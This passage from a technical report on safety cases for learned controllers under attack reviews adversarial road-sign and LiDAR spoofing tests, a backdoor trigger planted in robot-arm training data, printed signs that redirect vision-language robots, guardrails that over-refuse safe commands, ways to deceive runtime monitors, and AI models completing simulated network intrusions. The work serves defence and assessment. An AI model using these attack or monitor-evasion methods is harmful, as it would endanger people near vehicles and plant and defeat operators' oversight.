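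Coarse ratings can be enough to choose between designs. Asplund and colleagues describe a ship on which anyone could switch the engines into a mode that improved performance for a while but wore them out. The security engineers wanted a password, with a lockout after repeated mistakes. The safety engineers objected that a crew in danger might need the mode at once. The teams compared three options:

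| Option | Security: likelihood and impact | Safety: likelihood and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave access open | High, high | Low, low |
| Require a password | Low, low | High, high |
| Lock the room | Medium, medium | Low, low |

They chose the lock, although it would not record who had changed the mode. They did not need a frequency to see that the other two options each had a serious weakness. But the same ratings could not show that the ship met a target of one accident in 100,000 years, because a rating such as "medium" cannot be used in that calculation.

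Security levels, such as those in IEC 62443, are better suited to buying and checking equipment. A company can write the required level into a contract and check whether the supplier has provided the corresponding functions. Marszal and McGlone stress that a safety integrity level corresponds to a probability of failure, whereas a security level describes qualitative measures. An engineer therefore cannot enter "level 3" into a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as if it meant one failure in 1,000. When the IET published its code, there was also no accepted standard for deciding how strongly to protect a layer based on how much risk reduction the safety analysis credits to it.

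| Method | Decision it can support | Decision it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack feasibility rating | Which weakness to fix first; which of several designs to choose | Whether the accident rate meets a numerical target |
| Required security level | What to specify, buy and inspect | Whether the installed functions would stop a particular attack |
| Assumed success | Whether to add protection out of an attacker's reach, or remove a network connection | How to divide a budget among scenarios that all have serious consequences |
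| LOPA run backwards | How rare attacks must be for a design to meet its target | Whether attacks really are that rare |

Permission to operate needs more than one of these. Where a safeguard that attackers cannot reach makes the result of a successful attack tolerable, the safety case can rely mainly on that safeguard and needs no attack rate. Where no such safeguard exists, or it is not reliable enough, the case should state how rare successful attacks must be, who judged that they are at least that rare, and why. The IET wants every assessment, numerical or not, to include a measure of confidence. For the factory vehicle with the added scanner, the company might claim that attacks will defeat all the software layers less than once in 100 years, and record its confidence as moderate because the vehicle's supplier still has remote access. A reviewer who considers moderate confidence too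 low can ask the company to remove the remote access or fit another wired safeguard.

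## What tests show about learned controllers under attack

A reviewer needs to know how the shuttle bus's learned controller behaves when an attack succeeds, as well as how rare attacks are, because the bus has no safeguard that could fully replace the controller. An attacker might feed the controller false images or tamper with its training. Engineers can attack the controller and measure the result, prove that small changes to its inputs cannot alter its output much, or measure how often a monitor catches its mistakes.

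### Altered road signs and four production cars

Researchers have known since about 2017 that a printed pattern on a road sign can stop a neural network from detecting the sign, but they had mostly shown this on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the patterns on publicly available neural networks. They drove each car past the altered sign at 5 miles per hour in good light and checked whether the car's display showed the sign.

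The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, with three runs of each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between academic models.

Part of the explanation seems to be that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it, even if it has been out of sight for a minute. To hide a stop sign from such a car, the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments and the pattern works 90 per cent of the time at each, independently. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is:

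0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Because the car remembers a sign once it has detected it, a fake sign needs to be detected only once. A fake that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment would succeed at least once in ten independent moments with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A safety case can cite this memory as a defence against hidden signs, but must also list it as a weakness against fake ones.

The results are fairly reassuring about attackers who have never seen a car's software, except that two of the six altered stop signs tested on one car fooled it every time. The evidence is thin, though. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A symbol missing from a car's display at walking pace also doesn't show that the car would drive through a junction.

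Cars that steer directly from camera images may have fewer layers to absorb an error. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a physical test vehicle that was supposed to drive straight but instead followed a series of patterns shown on a phone screen in its view. It steered left, right and straight as the patterns changed, and followed the whole sequence in both settings tested.

An attacker can also falsify the vehicle's position without interfering with the camera. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), laser interference with the LiDAR of real ground vehicles produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms tested. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier versions often failed. They report that their defence, which compares the LiDAR position with one calculated from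 inertial sensors that the laser cannot affect, detects the attack and limits the drift. A monitor needs a source like this that is independent of the sensor it checks. But inertial estimates also drift, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement, and a patient attacker might stay within that tolerance.

### False readings on the grid, in the air and at sea

For controllers of fixed plant, much of the evidence comes from simulation. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) describes a learned controller for a simulated local electricity network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller reads the voltages around the network and adjusts inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries to keep the voltages within 5 per cent of nominal. The attacker knows everything about the controller and can shift each voltage reading by up to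 10 per cent of nominal, which is enough to make a dangerous voltage look normal.

Over 50 simulated days without an attack, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations. A simple attack raised this to 3,000, and one that refined its false readings step by step raised it to 5,437. Yet the refined attack changed the readings less, with 44 per cent of its false readings at the permitted limit, compared with 92 per cent for the simple attack. The simple attack worsened the controller's overall performance score more, so a developer who watched only that score would have prepared for the attack that caused fewer violations.

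The defence was adversarial training, in which the controller practises on falsified readings.

| Controller | Violations under the simple attack | Violations under the refined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against the simple attack | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against the refined attack | 0 | 0 |

The strong result in the bottom row comes from a test in which Chung and Zhang used the same attack settings as in training. The middle row is a better guide to what happens when a real attacker is cleverer than the simulated one. Training against attacks slightly improved this controller's score without an attack, whereas it greatly reduced the precision of the sign-reading robot in Dong and colleagues' tests. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that such training gave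 inconsistent protection against an attacker whose only specific knowledge of the controller was a set of recordings of it behaving safely.

Two papers on learned drone controllers show how quickly a new type of attack can make a good test result out of date. *ARMOR* (2025) presented a defence that completed 88 per cent of missions and had no crashes under five types of physical attack, including false satellite positions. *ASGARD* (2026) considered attacks on the controller's commands as well as on its sensors' readings. In the flight it illustrates, a drone with the ARMOR defence became unstable and crashed. ASGARD's own defence completed 67 per cent of missions and crashed in 10 per cent when the attacker altered all the commands at once.

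In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) ran trials with autonomous vessels at sea because laboratory results often differ from field results. They attacked the software that identifies nearby objects for a remote operator. Their defence combined cameras, radar and the identity signals that ships broadcast. At best, it removed all of the error from printed patterns or false signals, but only 35 per cent of the error from attacks on several inputs at once. In one such attack, the team broadcast a false ship identity at the position of a small real object, such as a buoy, so that the radar and camera also had something to detect. A basic system for combining the inputs accepted the false identity. A safety case that relies on sensors checking each other therefore needs a test in which one attacker deceives several of them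 at once.

### A hidden trigger in an industrial robot

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned training data on two commercial robot arms. The robots learned to sort screws and pack parts by imitating recorded demonstrations. The attacker could only tamper with the recordings, and changed five of them, a tenth of the set. In those five, an ordinary workshop object was in the camera's view and the robot dropped what it was carrying.

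| Robot and task | Correct runs without the object | Runs in which the object triggered the fault |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, packing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, packing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

An acceptance test without the object would have recorded 37 correct runs out of 40, a result consistent with a competent robot that makes a few ordinary errors. Common types of monitor would probably have missed the fault too. The dropping motion stayed within the arm's speed and force limits, and a monitor that flags unusual images is unlikely to flag a familiar object on a workbench.

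Zhang and colleagues first tried to repair the sorting policy by training it further on clean demonstrations. With the trigger object in view, the retrained robot still dropped the screw in three or four runs out of five and never completed the task. They had more success with a filter that removes suspicious background objects from the image before it reaches the policy. The fault then appeared in one run out of five, but the paper also counts all five runs as successful, which seems inconsistent. The filter barely slowed the robot. However, it works only if the trigger is in the background, so an attacker who knew this could defeat it by putting the trigger on the screw.

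Five runs per defence are too few to give a useful failure rate. The experiment does show that a backdoor can survive on real industrial hardware and that a clean test record is no evidence against one. The safety case has to rely instead on records of where the demonstrations came from as evidence against a backdoor.

### Robots that can read

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. These models help a robot follow spoken instructions and make sense of unfamiliar scenes, but the robot may also obey a sign that somebody has put in front of it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with an attacker who could query the model but could not inspect it or touch the vehicle. In one simulated task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on an empty roof instead of a crowded one. With the attacker's sign on the crowded roof,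 OpenAI's GPT-4o chose that roof for about 71 per cent of images that the attacker had not used to prepare the sign, compared with none when the sign was absent.

The attack, using signs printed on paper, also worked on a small robotic car. In the best case, it succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. An attempt counted as a success if the model issued the wrong command, so a separate brake might still have stopped the car.

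A second model, InternVL, was harder to mislead in new scenes. In the driving task it gave the attacker's preferred answer 51 per cent of the time, but it also gave that answer 33 per cent of the time when there was no sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text. Both models are now old, but if that explanation is right, newer models will not necessarily be safer.

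Patterns without any words can also disrupt robots of this kind. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on a real robot arm, with 50 trials of each task in each condition. A printed pattern in the camera's view cut the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another.

Any new object in view might distract a robot a little, so attack tests need a harmless pattern for comparison. In benchmark tests of a similar robot policy, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a failure rate of 23.5 per cent with no pattern and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one. If the same 16-point increase applied to the real arm, it would explain only about a quarter of the loss on the first task and a third on the second. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy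 partly compensate for bad decisions on a real robot, which can hide some of the damage, though its own pattern still caused every attempt to fail.

### What a robustness proof covers

All these experiments share a limitation, which is that the next attacker may find something the testers did not. A formal robustness guarantee removes it within a stated range. It has the form:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

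Here x is the true input, x′ is the altered one and f is the controller. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change in any single reading. The guarantee limits the change in output to δ for disturbances up to ε.

For the fuel tank policy, ε might be 2 percentage points of tank level and δ might be 3 percentage points of valve opening. If the policy opens the valve 5 per cent when the level reads 94 per cent, the proof shows that it would open the valve at most 8 per cent for any level reading from 92 to 96 per cent, provided the other readings stay the same. No number of tests could show this, because there are infinitely many possible readings in that range.

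One way to get such a proof is to calculate a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in input. In the tank example, L = 1.5 would be enough. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses this approach to certify a learned heating and cooling controller in a simulated eight-zone building, with a margin of 2.003°C. Even if the whole margin could absorb false readings, an attacker who made a 30°C room read as 19°C would introduce an error of 11°C, far more than the margin allows.

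Larger controllers are harder to certify. Chung and Zhang's grid controller has four hidden layers of 512 units, with about 786,000 weights between those layers alone. Chung and Zhang searched for harmful readings within a disturbance of 0.1 on every voltage reading, but did not prove that they had found the worst. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) observes that exact proofs can be difficult to scale to deep networks and to plants with many variables. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be too wide, so they can fail to certify a safe controller.

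Limiting the error in one output also does not limit its effect on the plant over time. A valve that is 3 points too far open for a second is harmless, but the same error repeated for an hour could overfill the tank. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains that tools which check a network in isolation cannot show that the controlled system stays safe over time. Tools that include the plant can show this, but only for a limited period, because their approximation errors build up. To cover unlimited time, engineers can use a barrier certificate, a mathematical boundary around the safe states that the controlled system provably never crosses. That proof depends on an accurate model of the plant.

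The most serious gap is between the ε that the engineers choose and the changes an attacker can make. Someone who controls the data link to the tank can send any level reading, and a pattern on a wall can completely change part of an image.

Another part of the design can enforce the limit, however. Suppose the tank has a second level gauge, wired separately and out of the attacker's reach, and a simple circuit closes the valve whenever the two gauges differ by more than 2 points. The attacker can then falsify the policy's reading by at most 2 points plus the second gauge's error before the circuit closes the valve. If the engineers choose ε to cover that total, the proof applies to every false level reading that doesn't trigger the circuit. The safety case would need claims about both the circuit and the policy, which together are much stronger than either alone.

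### When the attacker deceives the monitor

*GUARDIAN* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety filters, which correct a controller's commands to keep the system within safe limits. The filter calculates how wrong its estimate of the system's state could be, given a stated limit on the attack, then chooses a command that is safe for any error in that range. In the comparison, one other filter let the system cross the safety limit, and two kept it safe but restricted it more than necessary. The result again depends on the attacker staying within the stated limit.

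Without such a limit, a monitor can fail completely. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of radio networks, points out that existing guarantees for monitors assume measurements are either perfect or wrong at random. Random errors make a monitor miss some dangers, but an attacker who controls the measurements can make it miss all of them. The bus's monitor brakes when the radar detects an object within 12 metres, so it would never brake if an attacker made the radar always report 30 metres.

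Software that looks for false data is also limited by the data it receives. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a trial at Purdue University's research reactor, in which the false data were meant to make a reactor at high power appear to have shut down. The trial assumes that the detection software receives the same data as the operators. The software can look for patterns that people would miss, but it has no independent measurements of the reactor to check the data against.

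Published detection rates also need a false-alarm rate beside them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared software that tries to block dangerous instructions to robots. The best at stopping attacks, RoboSafe, let through an average of 7.24 per cent across five types of attack. It also blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions, so most of its apparent skill may come from refusing nearly everything. Even the 7.24 per cent is less comfortable than it looks if the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

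1 − (1 − 0.0724)¹⁰ ≈ 0.53

An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than one who ignores the monitor, so a test against adaptive attackers is more persuasive. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) includes such a test. Its defence cut the success rate of one attack from 92.3 per cent to below 3 per cent, and adaptive versions of the attack did not do significantly better. The paper still cautions that a strong adaptive attacker might succeed.

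Even a tiny false-alarm rate is a nuisance for a controller that acts many times a second. If the bus's monitor checks ten decisions a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, a bus in continuous service will stop unnecessarily about six times a week.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on the type of failure and how detections are counted. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests two methods for detecting when a barrier certificate does not hold. In one system, an attack on the inputs invalidated a certificate that had been correct. From the starting state that produced the most alarms, the first method raised an alarm in every run and the second in 81.5 per cent. In another system, the certificate had been wrong from the start. There, the second method gave repeated alarms from 78.4 per cent of starting states and the first from only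 23.8 per cent. Quoting any one of these figures as "the detection rate" in a safety case would mislead readers.

Detection can also come too late. *RISK* (2026) gives an example from a chemical plant testbed with a heat-producing reactor and a scrubber that cleans its waste gas. The attacker slowly raises the feed and slightly reduces the cooling. The system detects the attack and locks the attacker out, and the operator follows the recovery procedure by increasing the cooling and venting gas to the scrubber. By then the process is under so much stress that venting raises the risk of releasing untreated toxic gas. The plant's controller is conventional, but a learned one would face the same problem. The safety case therefore needs to include the time from the start of an attack to its detection, and a test of recovery from the state the plant would reach in that time.

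### From results to claims

Suppose that testers put one printed pattern in front of the bus 50 times, in varied conditions, and the bus brakes for the dummy pedestrian every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the pattern's true success rate in those conditions is below about 6 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

This claim covers only one pattern. To support a claim about attacks in general, the safety case has to describe the search for them. For example, a team with a full copy of the model might have spent three months looking for a pattern that would hide a pedestrian from the complete bus, and found none. A reviewer can judge whether three months was enough and whether the team was as skilled as the attackers in the threat model. Like a feasibility rating, the result supports a claim that such an attack is difficult, but not that it is impossible. If the team finds even one pattern that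 works, it is a defeater that the engineers have to answer.

A proof can support a claim that a failure is impossible, but only for a stated model file and a stated limit, ε, on how much the attacker can change the controller's inputs. If the claim is about an accident, the proof also needs a stated model of the bus or plant. The safety case then needs separate evidence that the attacker cannot exceed ε, which will usually come from the sensors and wiring, not from the learned controller. Without that evidence, the engineers should present the proof as support for a claim about noise and small faults.

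A measured detection rate is the easiest of these results to misuse, because it looks like the failure probability of a protection layer. Entering RoboSafe's 7.24 per cent as 0.07 in a layer of protection analysis would be valid only if future attackers chose their methods in the same proportions as the benchmark and never learned which ones worked. The rate can support a claim about the named attacks if the safety case also gives the false-alarm rate, the delay before detection and what the testers knew about the monitor. The safety case should give the monitor no credit against an attacker who can alter the monitor's inputs.

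## How long a safety case stays valid

A three-month search for patterns that hide pedestrians from the shuttle bus provides evidence only about one model file, running on one version of the bus's software, against attackers with the tools available that year. The company will patch the software and retrain the model, and attackers will get better tools. After any of these changes, the safety case may no longer accurately describe the bus in service or the threat it faces.

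Ordinary safety arguments also go out of date, but usually at a rate engineers can estimate. For example, engineers know roughly how fast a relief valve corrodes, so they can set the inspection date in advance. A cyber argument can become untenable overnight at every site with the same equipment because a researcher has published a way around a password, even though the claim that relied on the password was already false before publication.

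### An urgent patch and a slow approval

In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in connected systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A safety function can rarely change that fast, because somebody has to show that it still works after a change. Here is a possible timetable, with invented dates, for the chemical reactor's temperature trip, which runs on a computer.

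| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier announces a flaw in the trip computer and releases a patch |
| 2 | A working attack appears online |
| 10 | Engineers finish tracing what the patch could affect |
| 25 | They finish testing it on a spare computer |
| 45 | An independent assessor accepts the results |
| 60 | The reactor stops for planned maintenance and technicians install the patch |

The trip is exposed to a known attack for 58 days. If the technicians install the patch at once, the reactor may instead run with a fault in the trip that nobody has found. Suppose there is one chance in 50 that the patch stops the trip from working, and that the fault would stay hidden for 60 days. The reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, as before, so the chance of needing the trip in that time and finding it broken is:

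0.02 × 0.1 × 60/365 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

The relief valve is the last layer of protection in either case. On these figures, the company should wait only if it believes the chance of an attacker both overheating the reactor and disabling the trip in those 58 days is below about 1 in 3,000. A chance that low is hard to believe once the attack is online, unless something else keeps attackers away from the trip.

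The answer could be different for the bus. It brakes hundreds of times a day, so a patch that disabled the brakes would almost certainly matter, and the figure rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 50. But a test drive around the depot would probably reveal the fault within minutes. The calculation also leaves out the danger of an unplanned shutdown, which can be considerable at a large plant.

Often the best first step is to isolate the equipment. Technicians can unplug the trip computer from the network and lock away the engineering workstation on day 0, without changing the program that closes the valve. The approval can then take the full 60 days. But the plant has to be able to run with the link unplugged, and the safety case should include a drill that shows it can. For some old equipment, isolation may have to be permanent. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many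 organizations already had'*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell points out that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls.

Designers can also reduce the conflict by keeping software that needs frequent patches, such as the remote access gateway, on a separate machine from the safety function. Patching the gateway then requires checking the connection between the two machines, but not reapproving the safety function.

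### Retraining and lost evidence

A patch to ordinary software changes particular lines, and engineers can trace which functions use them. They can't trace the effects of retraining this way. If the bus company adds 2,000 images of snow and trains the model a little further, the training program adjusts most of the weights slightly, and weights that help the model recognise a pedestrian in snow may also help it recognise one at dusk. The new model could be better in snow and worse beside a striped wall, and nobody can tell from the list of changed weights.

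Engineers can still reuse some of the old evidence about ordinary failures. If the new model gets an image wrong, either the old model got it wrong too or the two models gave different answers. Therefore:

λ(new) ≤ λ(old) + d

Here λ is the probability of failure on an image and d is the proportion of images on which the models differ. The invented figures for the old model gave a λ of about 0.00019. If the two models differ on 400 of a million images recorded in normal service, the new model's failure probability is at most about:

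0.00019 + 0.0004 = 0.00059, or one image in 1,700

This limit is three times the old figure, but having people check 400 images to see which model was right may lower it. The method takes little enough work to use for every update.

After the company retrains the model, an attacker can look for images on which the old and new models differ, so the search for harmful patterns has to start again. If the search takes three months and the company retrains every month, each report will describe a model that the company has already replaced. The company could hold back each new model until its search is complete, but the bus would then always run a model at least three months old.

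After the controller is retrained, the hazard analysis and the tests of the radar brake itself still apply if the bus and its route are the same. A robustness proof no longer applies, although software can sometimes recompute it quickly for a small controller. The proportion of the controller's mistakes that the monitor catches also needs measuring again, because the retrained controller may make different mistakes.

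Patching a security flaw can require retraining. If somebody publishes a pattern that prevents the bus from detecting pedestrians, retraining may be the only real fix, and the company would need to do it urgently even though it would invalidate much of the safety case's evidence. Until the tests are complete, the company can run the bus slowly enough for the radar brake alone to stop it in time, or take it off the road.

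Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. A new housing estate, brighter street lamps or more electric scooters would all change what the bus's camera records. This drift is gradual, and no supplier gives notice of it.

### How quickly assumptions about attackers expire

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model completed it until April 2026, when an Anthropic model did. Another range, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step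 attack.

| AISI's report | Range | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Not completed |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a better-defended company network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

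The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable versions would split nine successes at least that unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The December result is much stronger evidence. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an earlier version of Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the models to find.

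AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That assumption about attackers proved wrong the first time AISI used the test. AISI is a government body that specialises in measuring these models, so a plant operator who writes "such an attack would need a large expert team" into a safety case is unlikely to forecast better.

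AISI also estimates how fast the models are improving, from the length of cyber task that they complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two models then beat both trends, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. If the length doubles every D months, it grows over t months by a factor of:

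2^(t/D)

A carmaker's cyber security management certificate can last three years. Over those 36 months, the factor is about 23 if D is 8 and about 200 if D is 4.7. Neither factor should be used as a forecast in a safety case, because AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But the gap between the two factors is a good reason not to assume that attackers will stay the same for three years.

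At first, only a few companies control the most capable models, and they can refuse dangerous requests or ban users. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the closed models' most recent jumps. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

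### What simulated attacks leave out

The April and May ranges had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, some standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by another evaluator, Irregular, found that the earlier Astra's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. Both results can be right because the targets were different.

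Zero Energy is also an office network, and breaking into an office network does not make a reactor overheat. Cooling Tower is closer to a plant, but three successes in one simulation are little evidence about a real safety system. The failure in April doesn't show whether the model could attack the industrial parts of the range, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts first. AISI still regards its December figures as a minimum, since more money, better tools or human help could improve them. Outside the laboratory, adversaries already use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster, according to US National Security Agency guidance on OT reported by ExecutiveGov.

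These results bear most directly on claims about time and skill. In the earlier braking example, forging a command scored 41 points after the fix, which made its feasibility "very low". Suppose that an AI tool cut the time needed to less than a week and let an amateur do the work. Under the scoring method in ISO/SAE 21434, time would fall from 17 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 0:

41 − 16 − 6 = 19

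A score of 19 points means "medium" feasibility, which raises the risk value from 2 back to 4, where it stood before the fix. No test has shown that AI can make attacking a car this much easier. But 22 of the 41 points depend on an assumption about attackers' tools, which the relief valve's capacity does not. The other 19 depend mostly on access, equipment and secret knowledge, which AI affects less directly. A security team can do the same subtraction for every attack in its assessment to see which ratings would change.

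### Putting change into the argument

One template by Bloomfield and colleagues covers adaptation, so the safety case includes an argument about how the system will change. Its three main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

For the snow update, the first claim requires the company to consider whether to retrain the model at all, since it could instead keep the buses in the depot on snowy days. The second claim needs evidence that every bus is running the model file that the testers examined. A defeater might be that a depot restored last month's model from a backup, or that an intruder did so because that model had a known weakness. The third claim covers the training computers, the simulator and the update channel.

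The template treats changes to the infrastructure separately from changes to the system, which is useful because infrastructure changes are easy to miss. If the company moves its training to a new cloud supplier, the buses behave no differently that day, but every later model depends on a supplier absent from the safety case.

### Fixed dates and named triggers

The simplest policy is to review the safety case on a fixed date. Everyone knows when the review is due, and the company can't avoid it by deciding that nothing important has happened. But if changes occur at random times, a yearly review finds them six months late on average. In that time, an attack that needs a restricted AI model could become possible with one that anyone can download. *Dynamic risk analysis for Seveso sites* (2017), on European sites that handle dangerous substances, notes that risk analyses usually give a static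 picture of a site.

A review triggered by a named event is faster. Each trigger needs to point to a specific claim, because people told only to "review the case" are likely to update its date without reassessing it. Each trigger also needs someone who will notice when it occurs. The following triggers would suit most learned controllers.

| Trigger | Claim to reopen | Who should notice |
|---|---|---|
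| New vulnerability in a safety system or its engineering workstation | An intruder cannot disable this protection | Security team |
| Security patch or changed setting | The safety function still works, and in time | Maintenance team |
| Retrained or replaced model | The controller behaves safely when an attacker alters its inputs | Model developers |
| New data source, simulator or training supplier | Nobody has tampered with the training | Model developers |
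| New route, raw material or sensor, or falling accuracy | The tests reflect the conditions of use | Operators |
| New network connection or remote user | The protection is out of an attacker's reach | Network manager |
| Published attack, or a test showing that attackers need less skill or time | The threat model and feasibility ratings are still right | Security team |
| Unexplained shutdown, or more overrides by the monitor | The hazard analysis is complete, and nobody is interfering | Operators |
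| Failed drill or departure of experienced staff | People can run the plant without the controller | Site manager |

Triggers miss any change that is not on the list, and they can miss gradual change. Ten retrained models might each differ from the one before on 0.2 per cent of images, too few to reach the company's threshold, while the tenth differs from the first on as much as 1.8 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare each model with the last one that somebody reviewed in full, not with the one before it. A trigger can also miss a change because of how it is worded. AISI's better results in May came from a newer version of a model it had already tested, so a trigger such as "a laboratory announces a new model" would have missed them.

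A company can use both methods, with triggers to prompt a quick review and a fixed date to catch whatever the triggers miss. The right interval between fixed reviews depends on how much of the case rests on assumptions about attackers. In December, the NCSC advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which implies that an analysis currently lasts about a year. A plant protected by relief valves and wired trips could justify a longer interval than the bus company.

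### Safety cases that update continuously

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* used an example from aviation to propose dynamic safety cases, in which engineers connect measurements from the working system to the claims that rely on them. If the bus's safety case assumes that the monitor overrides the controller at most once in 1,000 kilometres, software can count the overrides and flag the claim as soon as the rate is too high, without waiting for a review or relying on someone to remember a trigger.

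Connecting measurements to claims is the difficult part. *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Nicholson and Hawkins, 2025) marks the places where evidence from operation supports an argument made during design, so that operators can concentrate on the parts of the case that concern them. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) considers vehicles and robots that combine in too many ways for engineers to approve every combination beforehand. It proposes building the case from modules and assessing it while the system is running.

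Practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work beside people.

Dynamic cases should work better for drift and wear than for attacks. The bus can measure how often its monitor intervenes, but not whether someone has started planning to attack it. Claims about attackers need outside information, such as vulnerability notices and AISI's tests, which a person usually has to interpret. The measurements can also be falsified, since an intruder who can alter the intervention count can make a false claim appear to hold.

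Independent reviewers also object that they approve a specific argument and its evidence, so if the case changes every week, their approval soon applies to a version that has been replaced. The company also controls the software that updates the case. A manager who wanted fewer warnings could raise the limit from one override in 1,000 kilometres to one in 500, and the software would show the claim as met again even though the bus had not improved.

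Supporters can answer this by restricting what the software may do. It could withdraw a claim, slow the bus or take it out of service without approval. Restoring the claim, changing a limit or rewriting the argument would need approval from the independent reviewer, who would work from a dated copy of the whole case. The reviewer would lose no authority and would learn about problems sooner than with a yearly report.

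Having a reviewer approve changes to the safety case works well as long as the reviewer has time to examine them. If the software withdraws a claim every few days, the company will press for quick approvals, and the reviewer may start to grant them without much thought. An attacker could cause the same problem deliberately by setting off the monitor until somebody relaxes its limit. The company should therefore have to explain each burst of warnings before the reviewer agrees to change the limit.

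## A worked example: an autonomous cargo ship

Suppose a company wants approval for a small container ship that sails into port through a busy channel with no crew on board. A learned controller chooses the course and speed to avoid collisions, and an operator ashore supervises. The ship is hypothetical, and all figures for it, its channel and its tests are illustrative. The company has to argue that nobody can cause a grounding or collision by sending the ship false information about its position and the traffic around it.

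### What studies of similar ships found

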